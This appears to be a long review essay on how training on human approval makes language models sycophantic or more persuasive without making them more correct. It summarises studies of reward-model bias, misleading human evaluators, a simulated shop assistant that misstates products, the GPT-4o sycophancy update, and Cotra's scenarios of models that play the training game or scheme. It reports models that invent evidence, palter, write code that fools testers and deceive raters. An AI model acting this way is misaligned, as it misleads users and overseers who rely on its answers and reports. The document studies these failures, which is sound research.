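Training on approval reinforces whatever behaviour tends to earn higher rewards, whether that is a confident tone, a tidy layout or a correct answer. If correct answers tend to earn higher rewards, the model becomes correct more often. But on questions where an agreeable answer earns more approval than the correct one, training makes the agreeable answer more likely and the correct one less likely.

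None of this requires the model to want approval, or even to know that raters exist. The clearest illustration is best-of-N selection, in which a developer samples N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues similarly prove that this procedure makes agreement more common among the chosen answers if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the reward ranking. The model doesn't change, so it can't have acquired a motive. A student with an appearance goal may choose the impressive answer to look able, but here selection alone is enough to produce the same choice. Whether models also learn to represent the rater is a separate question.

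### When the effect weakens or reverses

Optimisation amplifies good and bad preferences alike, so the simplest way to reverse the effect is to have raters who reward accuracy. In the table's last row, raters prefer the correction by the same 62%, and the same training cuts agreement from 40% to 8%.

Who rates the answers may matter a great deal. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from prompt writers produces more sycophantic models than training on ratings from independent people.

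Figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly fit this explanation, though they didn't test it. For false claims about morals or relationships, the gap in favour of validating answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less validating answers, with a gap of −2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and models, any of which could explain the difference.

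Adding raters helps only if they make different mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that people who rate under the same conditions may share a bias, in which case checking whether they agree won't remove it.

A model that is confident of the right answer is harder to shift. In the example, a model that starts out agreeing with the false belief 2% of the time reaches only 13% at β = 4. With two kinds of answer, the change is proportional to the product of their starting probabilities, which is 0.24 for the model that starts at 40% and about 0.02 for the model that starts at 2%. But confidence gives only limited protection, since at β = 8 the model that started at 2% would agree 53% of the time.

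The direction can also change as optimisation gets stronger, because e^(βr) gives rare answers with very high rewards much more weight as β grows. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of corrections have a reward of 0 and 1% are so well explained that their reward is 3. A model that starts by agreeing 40% of the time would agree 60% of the time at β = 1, but only 2% of the time at β = 4. Here, strong optimisation favours excellent corrections. More worryingly, it could just as well favour a few exceptionally persuasive false answers if those had the highest rewards. Testing a lightly optimised model therefore may not show what further optimisation will do.

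For a similar reason, counting how often agreeing answers win isn't enough to show that the reward favours agreement. If raters mildly prefer most agreeing answers but almost always reject a few, those losses can make the average reward for agreement lower than the average for correction. Real choices also may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case raters' bias toward agreement guarantees a biased reward only if it is large compared with the reward model's error.

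### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common the bias is in practice, using questions from Sharma's test set in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

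The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested one. It was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not solve the problem.

This also means the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure may be somewhat too high as an estimate of bias toward false beliefs. The instruction to support the user may have produced warmer or more assertive answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and a reward model's preference for "blue" there isn't sycophantic.

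The researchers then divided the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first set and less sycophantic on the second, as the theory predicts. This is useful evidence that a bias measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, but the test isn't very demanding because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and choose the answers.

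They also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. That fits the theory too, but we can't tell from one comparison how common such an increase is.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval training

The theory explains how approval training can increase sycophancy, but not how much of a finished model's sycophancy comes from that training. Approval training may account for only some of it, since Sharma observed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

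In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Models trained only on web text and example answers already had at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. In one model, OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, agreement with users' opinions rose most at a later stage, by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Adding mechanical checks therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic.

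Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 741 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of 30 models. They presented each model with a verdict on a moral question as if it were the model's own, then had a user push back. Most models already gave way before any training on example answers or preferences, and later training sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the average tendency to give way.

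The pattern of which questions a model gave way on formed mostly in the later stages, and models built from the same starting point gave way on different questions. Approval training may therefore change where a model is sycophantic even when its average score stays the same. But Huang and Cai counted every change of verdict, including changes from wrong to right, so they measured willingness to give way more than sycophancy itself.

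Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect in OLMo 3. They challenged the model's correct answers to factual questions. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. On a comparable measure, Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points in the same model, from 60.5% to 63.8%. They used mathematical and medical questions and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, while Blank and colleagues averaged over eleven short challenges. The rate in Yang and colleagues' test was already high before preference training, which left less room for an increase and may explain part of the difference.

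The larger rise also did not come from a visible preference for agreement. In OLMo 3's preference data, chosen answers agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones did (5.9% and 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Training on these preferences should have made the model less sycophantic.

The source of the answers seems to explain this. For about half the data, the developers had one large model write every chosen answer and one small model write every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to back down when challenged. OLMo 3 apparently picked up this tendency by learning to prefer the large model's answers, even though those answers looked harmless. When Blank and colleagues trained on this half of the data alone, the model backed down 35% of the time. When they swapped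 the chosen and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

This complicates the account from Shapira and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Agreement can still grow because it is correlated with the learned reward. The OLMo 3 case shows that this correlation can arise without raters who like agreement, so a developer can't rule out the problem by checking the preference data for flattery.

Approval may also have contributed to the sycophancy that comes earlier. Many of the example answers, like Tülu 3's, came from models that had already been through preference training, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

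### Correcting the reward

If a biased reward causes the increase, a developer could try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. The right penalty for each prompt is

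$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero and training proceeds as usual. In the antibiotics example, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.5. It cancels the raters' bias, and the model agrees 40% of the time however strong the optimisation is. Within each group, better answers still gain on worse ones, so the model can go on learning to write clearer corrections.

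The correction lowers the score somewhat, because the model gives raters fewer of the agreeing answers they prefer. Of all policies that meet the constraint, this one departs least from ordinary training, but the loss of helpfulness could still be large. The researchers proved the result mathematically and did not train a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

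In practice, it is hard to know when to apply the penalty. A developer needs a detector for agreement, including agreement implied only by what an answer leaves out. The developer also has to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Any detector will make mistakes, and a policy trained against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by endorsing a false belief in wording that the detector classifies as neutral. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt is also impractical at scale. A single penalty for all prompts is easier to set, but it controls only the average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts while it falls on others.

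Even with a perfect detector, the penalty would only stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it already was. In the example, the corrected model still tells 40% of users with a cold how to schedule their antibiotics.

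## Have models trained on approval become more convincing without becoming more correct?

Some have, but the best-known experiment is weaker evidence than it first appeared. The model in that experiment had little chance of finding the right answers, and the reward model could not recognise them. Evidence from a simulated shop and ChatGPT also suggests that approval can rise while answers get worse. The outcome seems to depend largely on what the rater or reward model can check.

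### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured correctness and human approval separately, before and after approval training. In a reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In a programming task, a second model wrote a Python program to solve a hard algorithmic problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

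The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. A task-specific reward model imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and a general one imitated the votes of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Because evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This is strictly speaking a verifiable reward, but it correlated more strongly with evaluators' approval (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

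People then judged answers to 250 questions in each task. Thirty-five experienced readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per reading question and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

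| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to the trained model failing on different questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Approval rose by only 6 points in that setting, so they must also have rejected more of the correct answers.

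The evaluators don't seem to have been careless. Those checking programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it might begin by defending one option and end up defending the other, which evaluators easily noticed. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more believable. The trained model was also better at finding real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

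The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried. It made fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, and its code was harder to follow. In one case, the model's programs from before and after training were both incorrect. Evaluators caught the earlier program on their first test but approved the later one, even though it passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

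Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, to see whether any reinforcement learning would have the same effect. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People accepted wrong answers much less often than after training on the approval-like rewards. On the reading task, this training did not reward good explanations, so evaluators often found the models' explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure.

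The researchers tried to detect misleading answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe did little better than chance on programs from approval training, although similar probes had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them.

### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work but came to dispute it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. When they reran the code for the reading task with the general reward model, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen's team had published from before approval training already answered B 88.5% of the time.

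The code turned out to cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. For 86–88% of the questions, it did not. The policy could only guess at most answers. Each question had two options, and the policy's accuracy in the original experiment was about 52% before training and 50% after.

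The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how plausible the argument sounded but not whether the story supported it, so an invented quotation could score as high as a real one. Training on this reward could easily have taught the policy to argue more persuasively but could hardly have taught it to read more accurately.

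Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup by switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also had the policy reason before it answered, told the reward model to judge whether the argument was correct, and used a checker to mark which quotations matched the story word for word. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward went up.

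This is good evidence that the original result doesn't apply to approval training in general, but it doesn't show that approval training is harmless, even on this task. The repaired model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and without a new human study we can't tell whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues also repaired only one of the three settings. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, a lot for an academic group.

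In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but restored the two old faults, shortening the stories for the policy and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return. Changing the model and prompts was enough to remove it, so the test doesn't support their claim that the two faults were entirely responsible for it.

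Their definition of reward hacking also matters, because it required accuracy to fall while the reward rose. It would have excluded a model that learned to argue more persuasively while its accuracy stayed at chance, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the model to write dense code, which could partly explain why evaluators found it hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a programming model, so the programming result is still open to doubt, but it has held up better than the reading results.

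### The reply

Wen and colleagues defended the setup as realistic. They argued that a reward model without the article is a fair simulation of people who rate answers under time pressure, because those people can't check a long article either. They pointed out that human judges in earlier research had not seen the full stories. They also argued that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may still have to do so.

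The reply is somewhat persuasive, since many raters presumably approve summaries of documents they haven't read, but it doesn't fit this experiment very well. The evaluators had the passage on their screens and three minutes to consult it, while the reward model didn't have the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier research had other information to help them. A developer who noticed that most training questions were unanswerable would also surely fix them.

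Readers could not easily have spotted the problem, because the original paper doesn't mention the shortening. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it leaves the story out of the policy's inputs too, so the omission looks like shorthand. The problem matters because Wen and colleagues had presented their result as emerging from ordinary training, unlike earlier work that deliberately induced misleading behaviour. In their reply, they stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

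People did still accept more wrong answers from the trained models, even when they tried hard to catch the errors. The reading experiment shows that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward is assigned without access to the facts, but it can't show how often ordinary approval training has this problem.

### A shop assistant that knows the answer

In the reading experiment, the policy usually had no way to determine the right answer. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the model often could. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for the truth.

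Liang and colleagues simulated a shop in which a customer wanted a product with a certain feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices. The AI assistant could see the product descriptions. They varied what the cheapest product's description revealed about the feature, then compared the assistant's claims before and after approval training aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. The figures below are for Llama-3-8b, a small open model.

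| What the description showed | Said the product had the feature, before → after | Described the feature accurately, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No information about the feature | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Training made the assistant more accurate when the good news was true and much less accurate when it wasn't. The second and third rows are conflict items. Each of the three cases made up a third of the scenarios, so overall accuracy fell from about 71% to 44%. A test using only products that had the feature would have shown an improvement. Over the same training, customer satisfaction rose sharply, and more than 80% of responses earned the top rating.

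The assistant doesn't seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probability it gave to each statement as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement in the multiple-choice test, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it tells them it is false, and r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, either because it says what it believes or because it consistently lies and says the opposite. An index near 1 means the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

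Approval training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs changed less than its claims, so it could often still choose the right answer on the multiple-choice test after it had stopped giving that answer to customers. The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is a rough measure of belief, but a student who had forgotten the material would have answered wrongly in both settings.

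Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading statement worsened customers' purchases. After training, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For instance, an assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns and leave out the risks. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how good a purchase was.

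These results may not generalise far, because the researchers designed the shop so that customers couldn't check the claims, and they trained the assistant on satisfaction with those same kinds of conversation. Four kinds of misleading language, including paltering and unverified claims, increased by 27 to 58 points in the shop but by only 8 to 10 points in a separate set of 2,400 scenarios. A language model did the labelling, and people who labelled the same material agreed with one another only slightly, so these counts are less reliable than the figures for false claims about a product.

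### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led real products to mislead people. Their doubts concern training on paid annotators' judgments. In the best-documented case of trouble with user feedback, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

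Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company's standard tests, in areas such as mathematics and coding, also generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users had responded well. In effect, OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass.

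The case is less informative about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up reward. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It is also unclear whether the model made more factual errors. The problem OpenAI described was mostly bad judgment about when to agree with people, which tests with a single right answer seldom measure.

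Still, the account fits the idea that the mixture of rewards matters. GPT-4o had been trained on approval from the start, and the problem became serious when user feedback gained influence relative to another signal. OpenAI later tried to correct the reward. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites the company's report on GPT-5 as documenting a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

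### Tuning a model for a leaderboard

Developers also have a commercial reason to seek approval, because a good position on Chatbot Arena brings publicity. In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the publicly released version came 32nd when LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, tested it a few days later.

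LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers tended to be long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

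The evidence doesn't show that style alone put the experimental model ahead of the released version. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for length and formatting, the experimental model fell only from second to fifth. The rest of its lead may have come from features that the adjustment missed, such as a friendly tone, or from better answers. The gaps between models on the leaderboard were also often small, so a fall of many places doesn't necessarily mean a large fall in approval. Neither ranking shows how often the two versions were right, because both measure what voters liked.

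Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. A developer who tests many variants and publishes the best score is applying best-of-N selection to whole models instead of answers, and benefits from luck as well as quality. To show the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them.

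Singh and colleagues also compared preference with knowledge more directly. They trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena conversations. As that share increased from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena questions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%.

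Singh and colleagues read this as a sign that gains on the leaderboard may not carry over to other tasks. That seems right, but the extra wins may reflect real improvement on the puzzles and coding questions that Arena users like to ask, which MMLU doesn't test. The model learned from example conversations, with no reward for approval, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about approval training. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

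### Sycophancy in current models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and which way the user was leaning. The researchers found no trend towards more sycophancy in newer models and no sign that it had disappeared. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in their main experiment.

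That experiment involved 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. Its advice still brought people who had started on opposite sides 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had no chatbot. When a decision had an objectively correct answer, the advice made people slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot mentions. So a sycophantic model can still be useful, at least for decisions like these.

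They also gave some participants a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. People found it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If users rated answers this way during training, their ratings would discourage sycophancy beyond a certain point. This finding is hard to reconcile with the GPT-4o update, which users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like. One possible explanation is that the participants wanted help with a decision, while many ChatGPT users want company or encouragement. Instructing a chatbot to be sycophantic may also produce cruder flattery than training it on millions of ratings.

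Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured inappropriate agreement, which is closer to error. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they had written, each containing a claim that a model should question, qualify or at least not simply endorse. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also increased it, even when it came from a different user, while long stretches of neutral text slightly reduced it. A model's sycophancy therefore depends on its context as well as its training, and a developer who tests it without any personal context will probably underestimate the problem. OpenAI had also found that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

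The same researchers also tested using a language model instead of people to rate responses. They trained a small model using grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with a model trained using instructions that played those values down. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with the supportive instructions. The effect is small, especially since the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. But it shows that developers can introduce a preference for agreement without human raters, by writing kind-sounding instructions for an automated judge.

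### When approval taught the task

In the repaired reading experiment, training on approval taught the policy the task. The policy could find the right answer because it had the whole story, and the reward model could check the argument against the story, so arguing for the correct option was a good way to earn a high score. This fits the learning agenda account, in which students learn what the grader notices.

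In the original reading experiment neither condition held, and the model could improve its score only by arguing better. Having the facts isn't enough, because the assistant in the shop could read that a product lacked a feature but learned to say otherwise when customers rewarded it for doing so. More product information probably wouldn't have helped, but letting customers inspect the products before rating the assistant might have.

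Even when a mechanical check replaces human judges, a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct if the check is narrow. Wen's programming model learned to pass two easy tests, and its programs then got past human evaluators who relied on similar tests. Experts aren't a complete safeguard either if they look for the same few signs of quality each time.

Chandna and colleagues changed the model and the prompts as well as access to the story, so comparing the two reading experiments does not isolate the effect of access. Putting the faults back lowered the new model's accuracy, but it took the story away from both the policy and the reward model. To measure how much the reward model's access matters, researchers would have to give the policy the full story in every run and vary only whether the reward model receives it.

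## Do models come to seek approval, or only acquire habits that raters rewarded?

The assistant in the simulated shop told customers what they hoped to hear, as a student who wanted to make a good impression might. But an achievement goal is a reason for acting, and the same behaviour can have several reasons or none. The evidence so far shows that researchers can deliberately build a model that caters to its graders in general, and that many current models change what they do when they learn how their work will be checked. It doesn't show that ordinary approval training gives a model the aim of winning approval.

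Psychologists can ask students what they are aiming for, but researchers mostly have to infer a model's aim from its behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established way to do this reliably. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the path, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it.

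It seems likely that the model had learned that keys in mazes are worth collecting, but someone who saw only those moves might conclude that it wanted the key. Failure is also ambiguous, because a model that never reaches the goal may be unable to find it.

### Three explanations of one good answer

Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will help with a cold. The model politely says no, explains that viruses cause colds, and suggests rest. The answer is right, and raters like it.

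One explanation is competence, meaning that the model knows what causes colds and used that knowledge to answer the question. Another is that the model has separate habits that happened to earn rewards, such as opening politely, giving a short reason and saying that antibiotics don't treat colds. The third is grader-reading, a general tendency to work out what the grader wants and supply it. In that case, the model corrected the user because it had picked up signs that this rater checks medical claims.

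A mastery goal is the aim of becoming competent. A model can answer medical questions well without aiming at anything, so even clear evidence of competence would not show whether the model resembles a mastery-oriented student.

The same explanations apply when the grader is an automatic check. A model that guesses what a unit test checks is predicting how it will be graded, but it isn't seeking anyone's approval. This matters because much of the evidence below comes from programming tasks with automatic tests.

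### Why reward may produce only habits

The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes a dispute about whether training on a reward makes a model pursue the reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that this happens only under narrow conditions. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

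The case for habits is based on the idea that a reward during training makes the processes that led to the rewarded action more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot got the reward by recognising rubbish, picking it up and steering towards the bin, so training strengthens those steps. Training strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the robot was already having them and they helped to produce the action. If the robot later discovers a button that delivers the reward directly, it has no particular reason to press it.

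Training keeps whatever scores highest, so in the long run it should favour models that want a high score, but it also favours every other trait that reliably comes with high scores. If polite, correct answers win approval, training favours politeness and correctness as much as it favours the pursuit of approval. Similarly, evolution selected people for having offspring, and most people still care about their friends and their work for reasons that have little to do with reproduction.

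Gwern's position is strongest for algorithms that plan by estimating the reward of each possible action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. In the classic method of approval training, the policy generates its answers without estimating and comparing rewards.

But the argument for habits is weaker for language models. The robot started with no concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about exams, reviewers and reinforcement learning before any rater sees its work. A thought like "the marker will want a confident answer" may therefore already be available for training to strengthen. How often training strengthens such thoughts is an empirical question.

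Reward hacking doesn't settle whether a model seeks approval or has only acquired habits that were rewarded. A model that copies the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass, but it may not have cared about the score. A model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI, or it may want the reward as a means to something else.

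### Why reward may produce an approval-seeker

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), Ajeya Cotra compared training a model to hiring. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must choose an adult to run it, with no references and only the tests a child can devise. Some candidates, whom Cotra calls Saints, really want to help. Sycophants will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. Schemers have their own plans and will behave well until they have the job. All three kinds can pass the tests, so the child can't tell them apart from the results.

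Cotra's Sycophant is a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval by any means that works, which goes well beyond agreeing with a user's false belief. Cotra imagines a financial adviser model that learns to put customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns please them. If people discover the fraud and punish it, the model might become honest, or it might learn to hide the fraud better.

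A year later, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described a hypothetical model called Alex, which a company trains on human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex understands its training as an English student understands how a professor's politics affect grades. When the raters are mistaken, Alex can score higher by telling them what they already believe than by telling them the truth. Cotra calls acting on this knowledge "playing the training game".

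Cotra thinks more careful raters would not remove the incentive to deceive, because models would then be rewarded for learning what careful raters miss. An honest, obedient model could at best match the score of a model that deceives raters whenever this raises its score, and only if training contained no situation that rewarded deception. If even a few such situations remained, the deceptive model would score higher.

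This is a strong argument about which strategy scores highest, but training doesn't always find the highest-scoring strategy. In an example Cotra gave in 2021, a network that sees only red objects of a certain shape will usually learn to look for the colour, although looking for the shape would score just as well. The result of training depends partly on which strategies are easy to find. Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty is the simpler strategy, so training would tend to find it. Cotra wasn't persuaded, and settling the question would probably take experiments.

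Alex could also plan far better than any model of 2022, when Cotra wrote that GPT-3 had little understanding of its own situation. Models now understand their situation better, so the argument is more relevant to current models than to those of 2022, though it still describes a hypothetical scenario rather than observed behavior.

Schemers please the raters as a means to some other end, much as a student may flatter a teacher to get a reference without caring about the teacher's opinion. During training, a Schemer and a Sycophant could give identical answers.

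### What each explanation predicts

The explanations agree about the answers that training rewarded. They differ when something about the situation changes.

| Explanation | A new grader with different tastes | A new kind of task | Work that nobody will grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate habits | The old manner persists | Habits appear where the task resembles earlier ones | Little change |
| Grader-reading | The answer shifts to suit the new grader, even on points that training never rewarded | The model looks for what the grader will check | Less care, or care about different things |
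| Competence | The content stays correct, though the tone may adapt | Good work as far as the ability extends | Little change |

In the antibiotics example, the new grader might be sure that antibiotics cure colds. A competent model would still say that they don't. A grader-reading model would say that they do if it noticed the grader's belief. A model with separate habits would probably still give the correction it had learned for colds, but it might well agree with a grader who believed that antibiotics cure flu.

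Adapting to a grader can be part of answering well, just as a good doctor explains a cold differently to a child and to a colleague. To distinguish competence from working out what a grader wants, a researcher needs a question on which the new grader prefers a wrong answer. A single change of answer isn't enough, since giving way to pushback could be a habit. Better evidence that a model works out what graders want would be that it satisfies many different preferences, including some that were absent from its training.

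Unobserved work is harder to test, because the model must believe that nobody will check. If it suspects a test, a grader-reading model will behave just as a competent one would. A model may also combine all three, with its tone coming from habit, its arithmetic from competence, and its progress reports partly from grader-reading.

### What carries over from students

Two features of achievement goals have a reasonable counterpart in models. One is a standard of success. An achievement goal specifies what counts as doing well, and so does a training signal, whether it is a rater's choice or a passed test. But a training signal is more like a classroom's marking rules than a student's goal. Two students marked under the same rules can have quite different goals, and similarly, a developer who knows what earns reward doesn't yet know what the model has come to aim for.

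The other is attention to cues. The learning agenda account depends on students noticing what the teacher considers important, and models can similarly respond to hints in a prompt, in a user's message or in the files they work with. Researchers can measure this without deciding whether the model has a motive, which makes it the most useful part of the comparison.

Much of the rest does not carry over to models, including the anxiety and concern for self-worth that may lower the grades of students with appearance goals. A model can write that it is worried about disappointing someone, but that is a weak reason to think worry is making its answers worse. Dweck connected children's goals to whether they believed intelligence could grow, but training changes a model regardless of what it has learned to say about its potential.

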